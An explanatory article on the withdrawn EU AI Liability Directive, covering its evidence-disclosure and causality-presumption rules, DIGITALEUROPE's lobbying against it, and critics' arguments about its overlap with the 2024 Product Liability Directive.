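# DIGITALEUROPE's opposition to the proposed EU AI Liability Directive

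## What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems sue for compensation. Two days later, DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association of technology companies, argued in *New liability rules* (2022) that there was too little evidence for separate AI rules. In its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), it called for the proposal to be dropped. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025), and formally withdrew it in October with its notice *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

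The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have required national governments to change only their rules on proof in lawsuits over AI systems. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about certain AI systems. Article 4 would have required courts to presume, under set conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did or failed to do. The directive would have created no new ground for suing, and national law would still have defined fault, damage and causation.

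### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a roofer drops a tile on a parked car. Under fault-based liability, an owner who wants compensation usually has to prove that the car was damaged, that the roofer was at fault (he intentionally or negligently breached a duty of care) and that his fault caused the damage. She carries the burden of proof, so she loses if she fails to convince the court on any of these points.

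When an AI system causes damage, a person's fault, such as training the system on bad data, leads to an output, and that output causes the damage. The claimant then has to show that this particular fault led to this particular output. The Commission thought this could be excessively difficult or even impossible, because some AI systems are complex, autonomous and opaque. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which examines cases of physical damage in technical detail, attributes the difficulty to opacity, unpredictability and a lack of causality in the systems themselves. Many people also help design, build and run such a system, so a claimant may not know whom to sue. The Commission expected high up-front costs and long proceedings to deter some people from claiming at all.

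The Product Liability Directive, the EU's law on defective products since 1985, imposes strict liability, so an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. The 2024 version covers software, including AI, and national governments have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

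The Commission set out the limits of that route in its *Questions & Answers* (2022). Only private individuals can use it, and only for losses from death, harm to health or property, or lost data. Both individuals and businesses can bring a fault-based claim against anyone at fault, including a company that merely uses an AI system. Such a claim can cover any damage that national law recognises, which may include harm from discrimination or a breach of privacy.

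The Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by any other technology. It also cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of European companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the one named most often. AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned plans to clarify liability, and the Commission feared that each of the 27 member states would end up with its own rules. A Deloitte study for the Commission estimated that common rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%, and the Commission put the additional market value at roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion. Those figures depend on the forecast that governments would otherwise legislate separately.

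Business opinion influenced the directive's design. Most of the businesses that replied to the Commission's public consultation, which drew 233 responses, called strict liability disproportionate. They were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, especially the smaller firms. The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof for the time being and to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance in a review after five years.

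### Article 3: disclosure of evidence

Article 3, the disclosure rule, would have covered only high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes, such as recruitment, that the EU AI Act subjects to its strictest product requirements. The AI Act makes companies document these systems and keep logs, but it gives an injured person no right to see the records. Article 3 would have given injured people a way to obtain them. The Commission limited the rule to high-risk systems so that companies would not have to document harmless systems just as thoroughly in case somebody sued.

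A person could have used the rule before suing. She would first have asked the company for the relevant evidence. The company could be the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses it professionally (the 2022 text says "user"). The rule would also have covered importers and distributors that sell a system under their own name. If the company refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, presenting enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. The company would have faced no penalty at this stage for refusing.

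Someone who had already sued could ask the court for disclosure as well. She could seek evidence from a company she had not sued, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. Courts could also order companies to preserve evidence. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, a brief for the German think tank cep, argued that early disclosure would benefit both sides, because people with a weak case would learn this before going to trial and people with a good one would be more likely to bring it.

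The court could have ordered only the disclosure that was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. The Commission gave the example of an order limited to the parts of a record or data set needed to prove a breach of the AI Act. The judge would have had to weigh the interests of everyone concerned, particularly in protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. If a trade secret had to be disclosed, the judge could have restricted access to the documents and the hearing to a few people. Companies would have had a way to challenge disclosure orders.

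Under Article 3(5), if the defendant in a claim for damages did not hand over or preserve evidence as ordered, the court would have had to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The presumption was rebuttable, so the defendant could still have disproved the breach. A company outside the lawsuit would have faced no such presumption, only the usual means by which national courts enforce their orders.

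### Article 4: the presumption of causality

Article 4 concerned the first half of the split causal link, from the fault to the output. The court had to presume that half if all of the following held:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3(5). The fault had to be a breach of a duty of care that directly serves to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
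2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

The Commission gave examples of how these conditions would apply. If a company runs an AI system outside its permitted area of operation and the damage happens there, the breach quite likely influenced the output. A provider's failure to file documents with an authority is also a breach, but it is unlikely to affect what the system does, so a person with a physical injury could not rely on it.

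Under the text of Article 4, a court would have presumed only the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. Some short descriptions make the presumption broader. Even the Commission wrote in its questions and answers that a court could presume that the non-compliance "caused the damage", and *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) likewise describes a presumed link between fault and harm.

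For the provider of a high-risk system, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as the necessary fault:

- training, validation or testing data that did not meet the quality criteria
- a design that fell short of the transparency requirements
- a design that did not allow effective human oversight
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity
- failure to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system immediately

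The court would also have had to consider the provider's risk management. A claimant suing the deployer of a high-risk system could show that the deployer had not followed the instructions for use, had not monitored or suspended the system when it should have, or had given it data irrelevant to its purpose. The Commission noted that a deployer could also be at fault under other EU or national duties of care.

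Even then the presumption did not always apply. With a high-risk system, the defendant could block it by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. With any other AI system, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Kullas and Harta objected that nobody could tell in advance what "excessively" meant, and wanted the directive to define the term.

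Private individuals would have had more protection as defendants. The presumption would have applied to non-professional users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set them when required and able to do so. It would not have applied to someone who only bought a system and switched it on for its intended purpose.

Any defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage, for instance because something else did.

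Talks on the proposal paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. In July 2024 the Commission sent national governments a version updated to match the final Act. The updated *AI Liability Directive* (2024) replaced "user" with "deployer" and renumbered the references. It also changed the list of deployers' faults to require that input data be "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant, which gave claimants slightly broader grounds for alleging fault. The duty to monitor a system and, where appropriate, suspend it became a separate point in the list. The two articles otherwise worked as before.

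### Presumption or reversal?

The Commission decided against a full reversal of the burden of proof, which would have required the company to prove from the outset that it had taken due care or that its conduct had made no difference to the outcome. It feared that this would expose companies to higher liability risks and slow the uptake of AI, and businesses had warned against it in the consultation. The Commission called rebuttable presumptions the least interventionist tool available.

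cep's *AI Liability*, the short version of the cep brief, nonetheless described the presumption as one that "results in a reversal of the burden of proof". That is a fair description for the link between fault and output, but not for the claim as a whole. Once the conditions hold, the defendant has to disprove the link, which may be hard for the defendant too if the system is opaque. But the claimant must first prove the fault and the path from output to damage, and the presumed link must already look reasonably likely. The defendant has to disprove fault itself only if it disobeys a court order for evidence.

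### An illustration: the rejected job applicant

In a hypothetical case where the directive had become law, a woman applies for an accounting job at a large firm. The firm uses a software vendor's recruitment tool, which scores applications and automatically rejects the lowest. She is rejected within minutes, although she meets every requirement in the advertisement. She learns that other women with similar records were rejected in the same way, while less qualified men got interviews. The firm is the deployer, the vendor is the provider, and the tool is a high-risk AI system.

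It matters that the tool itself did the rejecting, because the directive left out damage from a human decision in which the AI system had only supplied information or advice. A claimant can trace such damage to a person in the ordinary way. The boundary is not sharp, however. Kullas and Harta point to a December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated an automatic credit score as itself a decision because banks relied on it so heavily. By the same reasoning, the directive would still have applied if a recruiter approved every score without looking. But the judgment concerned data protection law, so a court would have had to extend its reasoning to the directive.

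The applicant asks the firm and the vendor for the records behind her score, and both refuse. She goes to court, offering the advertisement, her CV and the other applicants' accounts as evidence. The judge finds her claim plausible and orders the vendor to disclose the log entries for her application and its documents on the quality of the training data. The order does not cover the source code, and only her lawyer and an expert may read the confidential parts.

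The documents show that the vendor trained the tool on ten years of hiring decisions that mostly favoured men, and never checked them for bias. She sues the vendor. If the court agrees that this breaches the AI Act's data criteria, and that those criteria directly serve to prevent discrimination, she has established fault. Because it is reasonably likely that such data lowered her score, the court presumes that it did, and she does not have to reconstruct how the model weighed her CV. If the vendor had disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would also have presumed the breach.

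The vendor can still win. It might show that the tool gives her application the same score after being retrained on balanced data, or that the original tool rejected her because she had left a compulsory field blank. It might also persuade the judge that she could prove the link without any presumption, using the logs and an expert she could afford. A claim against the firm would need different facts, for example that it had ignored an instruction to have a person review all low scores.

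She also has to prove that the score led to her rejection, which is easy here, and that the rejection caused her damage. Damage may be harder to prove because, if forty stronger candidates applied, she might never have got the job or its salary. National law decides whether a court can compensate her for a lost chance of employment or an injury to her dignity, so the same evidence could win her compensation in one Member State but not in another.

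## DIGITALEUROPE's case against the directive

The rejected applicant could have sued either the software's vendor or the firm that used it. DIGITALEUROPE represents both kinds of company. Its *Who we are* page lists 134 corporate members that produce or use digital technology. Its *About us* page, which has an older count of 109 corporations, also lists 41 national trade associations and puts the whole membership at more than 45,000 businesses. Renault, JPMorgan, American Express and the tank maker KNDS joined in 2025, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2025), a budget letter to members.

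Membership fees make up about three quarters of the association's income, which it forecast at €9.2 million for 2025. Members rank its policy priorities in a yearly survey, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2024) ties staff bonuses to members' ratings of its policy impact.

The €9.2 million also pays for events, office space and outside projects, so it is not a lobbying figure. Organisations declare their lobbying costs separately in the EU Transparency Register, a public database. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the Register to estimate that the digital sector spends €151 million a year on lobbying, a third more than in 2023. DIGITALEUROPE and its member Amazon were among the ten biggest spenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE responded to criticism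 of its lobbying on other laws by saying that it follows EU transparency rules and that its recommendations are public.

DIGITALEUROPE's only known statements on the AI Liability Directive are two short ones, from September 2022 and November 2024, and neither mentions Article 3 or Article 4. It has no known position paper on the proposal or response to the Commission's request for feedback, though the Commission's feedback portal may hold one. DIGITALEUROPE wrote about the burden of proof and disclosure at more length in 2020 and 2023, but the 2020 paper came before the proposal and the 2023 papers concern the Product Liability Directive.

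### June 2020: "little to no gaps"

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, together with a report on whether liability law needed to change. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) replied in June that it saw "little to no gaps" in the rules on safety and liability.

The Commission had described AI as complex, opaque and autonomous. DIGITALEUROPE answered that cars are complex too, with hundreds of suppliers, and that existing liability law works for them. It said opacity is mainly a problem with data-driven, probabilistic systems, and that many AI systems only support a human decision. It therefore considered "AI" a poor starting point for technology-neutral law, which applies the same rules whatever technology caused the damage. If DIGITALEUROPE was right, a special rule for AI would help some people who could prove their case without it, but not people who struggle to prove a fault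 in a complicated conventional machine.

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the Commission to wait. It expected the planned AI safety rules, which covered matters such as data quality and transparency, to resolve some of the concerns and so remove much of the need to change the burden of proof. It wanted to see "real-world" case studies in which the existing rules had proved inadequate before any change was made.

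Still, DIGITALEUROPE was open to some changes. It called a reversed burden of proof "a very sharp tool" but was willing to consider one in high-risk cases. Where proof would be an unreasonable hurdle for the claimant, the producer could be required to show that it had complied with the safety and responsible-AI rules. DIGITALEUROPE did not want producers to have to prove that their fault had not caused the harm, because they may not know how the claimant used the product. It would accept strict liability only in very exceptional cases, for harm to life or limb in public spaces. It also preferred EU-wide liability rules to diverging national ones.

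This was more accommodating than anything in its two later statements on the directive. DIGITALEUROPE's 2020 phrase "unreasonable hurdle" resembles Article 4's test of excessive difficulty for AI systems that are not high-risk. But once the presumption applied, a company at fault would have had to disprove the causal link, which is close to what DIGITALEUROPE had objected to.

### September 2022: too little evidence

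DIGITALEUROPE published its first statement on the directive two days after the Commission proposed it. The Commission had proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive on the same day as the AI Liability Directive, and the statement covered both without always separating them. DIGITALEUROPE called the existing liability framework robust and asked for only minor changes. It warned that new rules could increase legal uncertainty for everyone.

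DIGITALEUROPE cited the Product Liability Directive's more than 30 years in force as evidence of robustness, calling them "a sign of its strength, not a weakness". The sentence comes almost unchanged from the 2020 paper. But the long life of a strict liability law is weak evidence of how well people harmed by AI can prove fault under national law.

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the association's Director General, accepted that AI "may seem to pose some challenges" but saw too little evidence to justify major changes, especially obligations specific to AI. She said very few AI lawsuits were under way. She wanted liability law to stay technology neutral and thought the existing rules could be applied to AI.

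She didn't say how many lawsuits there had been or cite a source. Even if she was right, there could be few lawsuits because AI rarely harms anyone, or because the people it harms rarely sue. If the cost of suing deters people, as the Commission expected, the number of lawsuits would understate the problem.

At this point, DIGITALEUROPE asked policymakers to consider both proposals carefully and to balance consumer protection against innovation, but it did not ask the Commission to withdraw the directive.

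### 2023: objections to the Product Liability Directive

DIGITALEUROPE's detailed objections to easier proof and to disclosure come from the debate over the Product Liability Directive. In March 2023 it set out its own requests in its *Creating a proportionate Product Liability Directive* (2023). On 20 October it published a joint letter, its *Product Liability Directive* (2023), as the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission were about to negotiate the final text. Insurance Europe's *Product Liability Directive* (2023) names twelve signatories, including associations of insurers, drug companies, retailers and medical device makers. The signatories did not mention AI or the AI Liability Directive.

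| Subject | DIGITALEUROPE alone, March 2023 | Twelve associations, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Clarify what claimants must do and prove before a court eases it | Clarify this, and ease the burden in far fewer cases |
| Disclosure of evidence | Protect trade secrets better, for example with fines and a presumption of confidentiality | Limit disclosure to what is strictly necessary and proportionate; let defendants request evidence too |
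| Software | Make any wider definition of "product" clear and proportionate | Investigate the effects of including software |
| Defectiveness | Use more objective criteria and drop factors outside the manufacturer's control | Consider how the concept applies to software |
| Types of damage | Leave out lost data and psychological harm | Clarify which losses qualify |
| Small claims | Keep the minimum thresholds and update them | Introduce a threshold, as Parliament had proposed |

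The revised directive would have let courts presume part of a claimant's case if she faced "excessive difficulties", a term the signatories called vague. They feared that claimants would succeed without strong evidence and that the exceptions would in effect reverse the burden of proof. Parliament wanted to go further and let the "possibility" of a defect count towards a presumption. The signatories said this would lower the threshold to an absolute minimum, which is a fair worry, since almost any product could be defective.

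Their request for evidence from claimants addresses a problem DIGITALEUROPE raised in 2020, that a producer may not know how somebody used its product. If a customer claims that an update wiped her files, for instance, the company could ask to see the device and its history, and might find that she deleted the files herself.

### How disclosure could push firms to settle

The signatories warned that companies could face large disclosure costs before a case reached trial, and that many would settle weak claims to avoid them. They thought this would affect smaller companies most. They expected the main beneficiaries to be lawyers and litigation funders (investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the compensation).

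DIGITALEUROPE gave no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. A customer claims €20,000 from a small software company and has a 10% chance of success, so the company's expected loss in damages is €2,000. But a court orders disclosure, and the company has to search its records, redact other customers' data and pay lawyers to check what it hands over. Together with the rest of its defence, this costs €30,000.

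If the company cannot recover any of that money, fighting the claim costs it €32,000 on average, so settling for €15,000 is cheaper even though the company would probably win. In many European countries, however, the loser pays at least part of the winner's costs. If the company would recover €25,000 by winning, fighting would cost it €9,500 on average (ignoring the customer's own legal costs), and it should refuse to settle for €15,000. It would still save money by settling for €8,000, four times what the claim is worth on its merits.

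A company may also settle to keep documents containing trade secrets out of court, because recovering its legal fees would not make up for a competitor learning how its product works.

Most of the signatories' requests would weaken this mechanism. Narrower disclosure would reduce the €30,000, and stricter conditions for presumptions would reduce the claimant's chance of winning. A minimum threshold would keep out the smallest claims, where defence costs are highest relative to the sum at stake. Access to the claimant's evidence would help a company expose a bad claim early.

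The reasoning is sound, but how many companies would settle depends on what disclosure costs, how much of that cost the winner recovers and how strictly judges limit disclosure orders. The signatories offered no data on these. The same calculation can also work against injured people. Someone with a good claim for €20,000 may give up or settle for much less if proving it would cost €30,000.

DIGITALEUROPE raised these objections to the Product Liability Directive and did not repeat them in either of its statements on the AI Liability Directive. Some would also have applied to Articles 3 and 4 of the AI Liability Directive, which also relied on court-ordered disclosure and an undefined notion of excessive difficulty. The request for necessary and proportionate disclosure would have been less relevant, because Article 3 already contained that limit.

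### November 2024: one law too many

By the autumn of 2024, the EU had adopted both the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. In a statement of 5 November, DIGITALEUROPE's Bonefeld-Dahl called the AI Liability Directive "simply not needed" now that the Product Liability Directive covered software, including AI. She said that no examples showed a need for extra legislation and that the proposal only added complexity. She asked policymakers to drop the proposal and concentrate on applying the two new laws without harming Europe's young AI industry.

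She did not set out the overlap in detail, but a simple example illustrates it. If a defective AI system in a robot lawnmower injures a neighbour, he can sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive without proving fault. A second directive that made fault easier to prove would add little to his case against the manufacturer, but would give its lawyers another set of conditions to study. The overlap is much smaller for the rejected job applicant, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover a lost chance of employment and the applicant might want to sue the employer, which did not make the tool. Bonefeld-Dahl did not discuss such claims.

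She also backed "the many member states who are questioning this proposal", without naming them. Governments had shown little enthusiasm. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a general lack of interest since the proposal's publication and says the plan to include software in the Product Liability Directive led people to ask whether separate AI liability rules were necessary.

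In 2022, DIGITALEUROPE mainly argued that the old rules worked and that nobody had shown a need for new ones. In 2024, its main argument was that the directive would duplicate a new law. It still said that evidence was lacking, but "not enough evidence" had become the stronger claim of "no examples". Bonefeld-Dahl again cited no study or survey of cases, and she no longer mentioned technology neutrality or the number of lawsuits.

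DIGITALEUROPE had been wary of including software in the Product Liability Directive, though its new duplication argument depended on that inclusion. A year earlier, it had joined the other associations in asking for more investigation of the effects. The two positions are consistent, because a group can resist one law and, once it has passed, argue that it makes a second one unnecessary. But the duplication argument was not available in September 2022, when the reform of the Product Liability Directive was still a proposal that the group wanted to keep as limited as possible.

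DIGITALEUROPE's preference for safety rules over liability rules changed less. In 2020 it hoped that safety requirements would reduce the need for new liability law. In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), it called itself a strong supporter of the AI Act's overall objectives and focus on high-risk uses. Its 2024 request to concentrate on applying the Act is consistent with both positions.

In 2024, DIGITALEUROPE put a new emphasis on cutting regulation. "The easiest burden to remove is one yet to be put in place," Bonefeld-Dahl said. Later that month, DIGITALEUROPE told its members about a major campaign to keep the EU institutions focused on competitiveness and prevent a return to "over-regulation". Its eight top policy priorities for 2025 included applying the AI Act but not the AI Liability Directive, which may have been among 23 second-tier issues that the memorandum does not name. In December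 2025, DIGITALEUROPE nevertheless listed the directive's withdrawal among the industry's "key wins" of the year, without explaining what part its own work had played.

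## Where supporters and opponents disagreed

Consumer groups and injury lawyers also criticised the AI Liability Directive, but for doing too little. They generally wanted strict liability for AI, so that an injured person would not have to prove fault.

### The case for stronger rules

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), published with the proposal, gives an example of the difficulties an injured person faces. A company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city, and one employee supervises them remotely. A robot fails to recognise a colourful pushchair in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. It drives into the pushchair and injures the baby.

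The parents know only that the robot hit the pushchair. The robot's vision software may have misread the scene. The software's supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The employee may have been careless, or somebody may have sabotaged the sensors. An expert with access to the logs could rule out some of these causes, but the Commission thought it would probably be impossible to trace the collision to any specific input. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the parents could lose even if somebody had been careless.

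The parents never agreed to take this risk, and the companies hold the records. The Commission also argued that liability gives companies a financial reason to follow safety rules. That reason weakens if nobody can prove a breach.

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, thought the directive would leave people like these parents in much the same position, because they would still have to prove fault. BEUC's deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, called this "practically impossible" with black-box systems in *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022). She said consumers would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit scoring system discriminated against them. She was right that the borrower would have to prove fault, unlike the lawnmower's owner. But she gave little weight to Article 3, under which a court could have ordered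 the lender to disclose its records and presumed a breach if it refused.

vzbv's *Position Paper On AI Liability* (2022), from the federation of German consumer organisations, called strict liability "urgently needed". It also objected that the directive set only a minimum standard, which governments could exceed, and so would produce a patchwork of national rules. BEUC and five civil society groups, including Mozilla, asked again for liability without fault in BEUC's *Joint letter* (2025). They argued that most people who are harmed do not know which company in the supply chain was responsible.

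PEOPIL, an organisation of personal injury lawyers, wanted strict liability for deaths and injuries caused by AI. Failing that, PEOPIL's *Personal Injury Litigation in the Digital Age* (2024) asked for a reversed burden of proof on both fault and causation. It also asked for better access to evidence before trial and minimum rules on time limits for suing. PEOPIL's members represent injured people, so they have a professional interest in such claims, and DIGITALEUROPE's members have an interest in avoiding them.

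PEOPIL expected companies to warn of a "chilling effect" on innovation. It replied that the EU should not trade people's lives and health against the finances of industry, and should apply the precautionary principle, as it does in environmental law. This argument does not settle whether stricter liability would delay useful products. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, notes in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) that autonomous systems might significantly reduce accidents in many sectors. If they do, delaying them could also lead to deaths.

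Hacker (2023) made a more selective proposal in *The European AI Liability Directives*, calling the Commission's approach "half-hearted". He wanted strict liability only for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. A credit scoring system, by contrast, has to turn some people down, and strict liability could make the lender pay for legitimate refusals. Hacker preferred rebuttable presumptions for such systems. He also wanted safe harbours, so that companies would know in advance what they had to do to avoid liability.

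### Was there a problem to solve?

In 2022, DIGITALEUROPE's Bonefeld-Dahl said that very few AI lawsuits were under way. The Commission had already conceded in its impact assessment that the problems it expected had not yet arisen in any court case, and that it could not quantify their scale. It explained that most AI systems with the troublesome characteristics, such as autonomy and opacity, were not yet on the market. The Commission wanted the rules in place before these systems arrived, so that people would trust them.

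That explanation would weaken as more of these systems came into use. The best evidence for the other explanation, that people are harmed but do not sue, concerns cost. Legal experts consulted for the Deloitte study expected AI to make claims much more expensive in almost every country it covered, often more than doubling the fees for legal and technical expertise. In Austria, they estimated that AI would raise the minimum lawyers' fees by about €6,500 and the maximum by about €58,000. Even the smaller increase would be about a third of a €20,000 claim. The claimant might recover that money if she won, but she would have to risk it first. These figures are forecasts, and they do not show how many people have given up a good claim.

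The history of the Product Liability Directive is just as hard to interpret. DIGITALEUROPE treated its long life as a sign of strength. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) treats the small number of lawsuits, and the even smaller number of successful ones, as evidence that the directive failed to compensate people. PEOPIL adds that claimants in most countries preferred national laws that protected them better. A lack of cases under the directive therefore need not mean that people were unharmed or uncompensated.

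Businesses were more divided than DIGITALEUROPE's phrase "little to no gaps" suggests. In the Commission's consultation, 41% of the 85 business respondents to one question agreed that opaque and complex AI could make a claim difficult to prove, while 28% disagreed. About 54% agreed that victims were less protected as a result. But 52% disagreed that it was uncertain how national liability rules would apply. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent European business as a whole.

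### What the company survey measured

The Commission also argued that uncertainty about liability discouraged companies from using AI. Its main evidence was Ipsos' *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, a telephone survey of 9,640 enterprises in the EU, the UK, Norway and Iceland. The EU results are based on 8,661 of them.

According to the full report of a survey for the European Commission (2020), 33% of companies called "liability for damage caused by AI" a major barrier to using AI. The figure was 43% among companies that planned to adopt AI within two years. Interviewers asked companies which of eight external obstacles they had experienced as a challenge or barrier, and companies could call each one irrelevant, no barrier, a minor barrier or a major one.

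Both percentages leave out companies that considered liability irrelevant to them. Multiplying the two published shares gives a rough figure for all companies:

| Companies | Liability relevant | Major barrier, among those | Major barrier, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already using AI | 66% | 38% | about 25% |
| Planning to use AI | 64% | 43% | about 28% |
| No plans to use AI | 54% | 27% | about 15% |
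| All EU companies | 59% | 33% | about 19% |

The survey does not support the impact assessment's claim that liability is "the most recurrent barrier" to adopting AI. Of the eight external obstacles, only a lack of access to private data was relevant to fewer companies than liability. Of the companies that found a lack of funding relevant, 36% called it a major barrier, slightly more than the equivalent share for liability. Liability did come first among companies planning to adopt AI, but only by one percentage point.

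Internal obstacles were generally bigger. Of the companies that found these obstacles relevant, 57% called difficulty hiring skilled staff a major barrier, and 52% said the same of the cost of adoption.

The question also did not cover what companies wanted the law to do. Clearer rules might reassure companies unsure of their legal position, but those that simply fear having to pay damages would hardly welcome a law that made it easier to sue. The survey therefore shows that liability worries some companies, but it is weak evidence that they wanted this directive.

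### Were the rules too broad or too weak?

Companies worried that people could demand internal documents on little more than suspicion, and that trade secrets would leak. DIGITALEUROPE had raised these fears about the Product Liability Directive. On the AI Liability Directive itself, Eurochambres, which represents chambers of commerce, welcomed some harmonisation in *European Commission’s proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023) but was concerned about changes to national civil procedure. Its concern had some basis because, as Wagner notes, national law on manufacturers' fault included no comparable duty to disclose evidence.

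Article 3 of the proposal already contained several protections that companies might have asked for. It covered only high-risk systems, required a plausible claim, limited orders to disclose evidence to what was necessary and proportionate, and let judges protect trade secrets. Speculative requests should have failed under these tests, but much would have depended on how strictly judges applied them, particularly as the proposal did not define "plausible".

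That vagueness could also have hurt claimants. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, point out that someone without technical knowledge may not know how much evidence is enough. The company knows its own system and can argue that the claim is implausible, and it might withhold documents by vaguely citing confidentiality. Even a claimant who gets the documents may not understand them well enough to judge whether the company broke the AI Act.

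Ziosi and colleagues mainly objected that the directive would not have helped people who never discover the harm. Someone who is refused a loan knows about the refusal, but a woman who is never shown the advertisements for better-paid jobs that men see does not know she has anything to complain about. The researchers therefore proposed incentives for companies to share information with independent auditors, so that groups at greater risk of discrimination or errors could be warned.

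The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, wanted broader rules. It recommended applying Articles 3 and 4 to damage from any AI system, high-risk or not, and requiring companies to disclose information in an understandable form (EDPS, 2023). For example, the baby's parents could not have used Article 3 as proposed if the cleaning robots did not count as high-risk.

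However, this extension would add record-keeping for systems that are not high-risk, a concern Li and Schütte share with the Commission in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. They also note that the directive, as a minimum standard, might have allowed national governments to require disclosure for these systems. The Commission's limit to high-risk systems would then have protected companies in some countries but not others.

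Li and Schütte identify another gap in the directive, which covered only non-contractual claims. In France, someone who has a contract with the defendant generally has to sue under it. A French customer might therefore have been unable to use the directive against her own AI provider, while a German customer could have chosen between a contractual and a non-contractual claim. The rejected job applicant would not have had this problem with the software vendor, because she had no contract with it.

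The presumption of causality in Article 4 was even narrower. Bertolini found that it offered claimants limited benefits compared with what they first had to prove. The baby's parents would have had to prove that, say, the cleaning company was at fault for not installing an update before a court would presume that this fault had led the robot to misread the scene. If they could not work out who was at fault, the presumption would not have helped them.

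The text of the two articles better supports the critics who found them too weak. Companies had reason to worry about the cost of disclosure, since even a weak claim can be expensive to answer, but the proposal gave claimants no general right to search company files.

### Did the 2024 Product Liability Directive make the proposal redundant?

DIGITALEUROPE mainly argued in 2024 that the new Product Liability Directive had made the proposal unnecessary. The new law applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 version still governs older ones. So nobody could know in 2024 how well the new law would work in court.

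On paper, the revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants help similar to that in the proposed AI Liability Directive. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a defective product causes damage typical of the defect, the court presumes the causal link. Where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

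The main differences lie in whom and what the two laws cover:

| | Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Private individuals | Individuals, businesses and public bodies |
| Defendant | Manufacturers, including software developers, and sometimes importers, sellers or online platforms | Anyone at fault, including a company or person using the AI system |
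| Damage | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, loss of non-professional data | Any damage that national law covers, potentially including discrimination and purely financial loss |
| Fault | Not required, but the claimant must establish a defect | Required |
| Technology | All products | AI systems only |

Wagner compared the proposed Product Liability Directive and AI Liability Directive soon after the Commission published them and doubted that the second was needed. When an AI product injures someone or damages private property, the victim can sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive without proving fault, and with much the same help on evidence as the AI Liability Directive would give. Wagner concluded that the AI Liability Directive would "play no role at all" in such cases.

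He also expected it to do little against users of AI systems. Users have limited influence over how a system behaves, so the law gives them few duties to breach. A user who substantially modifies a system can become liable as its manufacturer.

Some cases would still depend on national law:

- A self-driving car damages a delivery van. The van's owner cannot use the Product Liability Directive if the van is used only for business, although the owner of a private car hit in the same accident can.
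- A bank's AI system refuses someone a loan because of her ethnic origin. She may have suffered discrimination and financial loss, but no injury or damage to property.
- A company supervises a robot carelessly, and the robot injures a passer-by. If the robot was not defective, he has to sue the company under national law.
- An expensive autonomous machine destroys itself. The Product Liability Directive excludes damage to the defective product, which Bertolini thinks may often be the largest loss in an AI accident.

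Wagner acknowledged that the AI Liability Directive would help with business property, some purely financial losses and violations of personality rights, such as privacy and dignity. He called this "certainly not nothing, but also not much". Even in these cases, the claimant would first need a right to compensation under national law. He thought that in Germany, for instance, unequal treatment would normally violate personality rights only if it also demeaned the victim, though the AI Act might lead courts to be more generous. He warned against open-ended liability for financial harm caused by carelessness.

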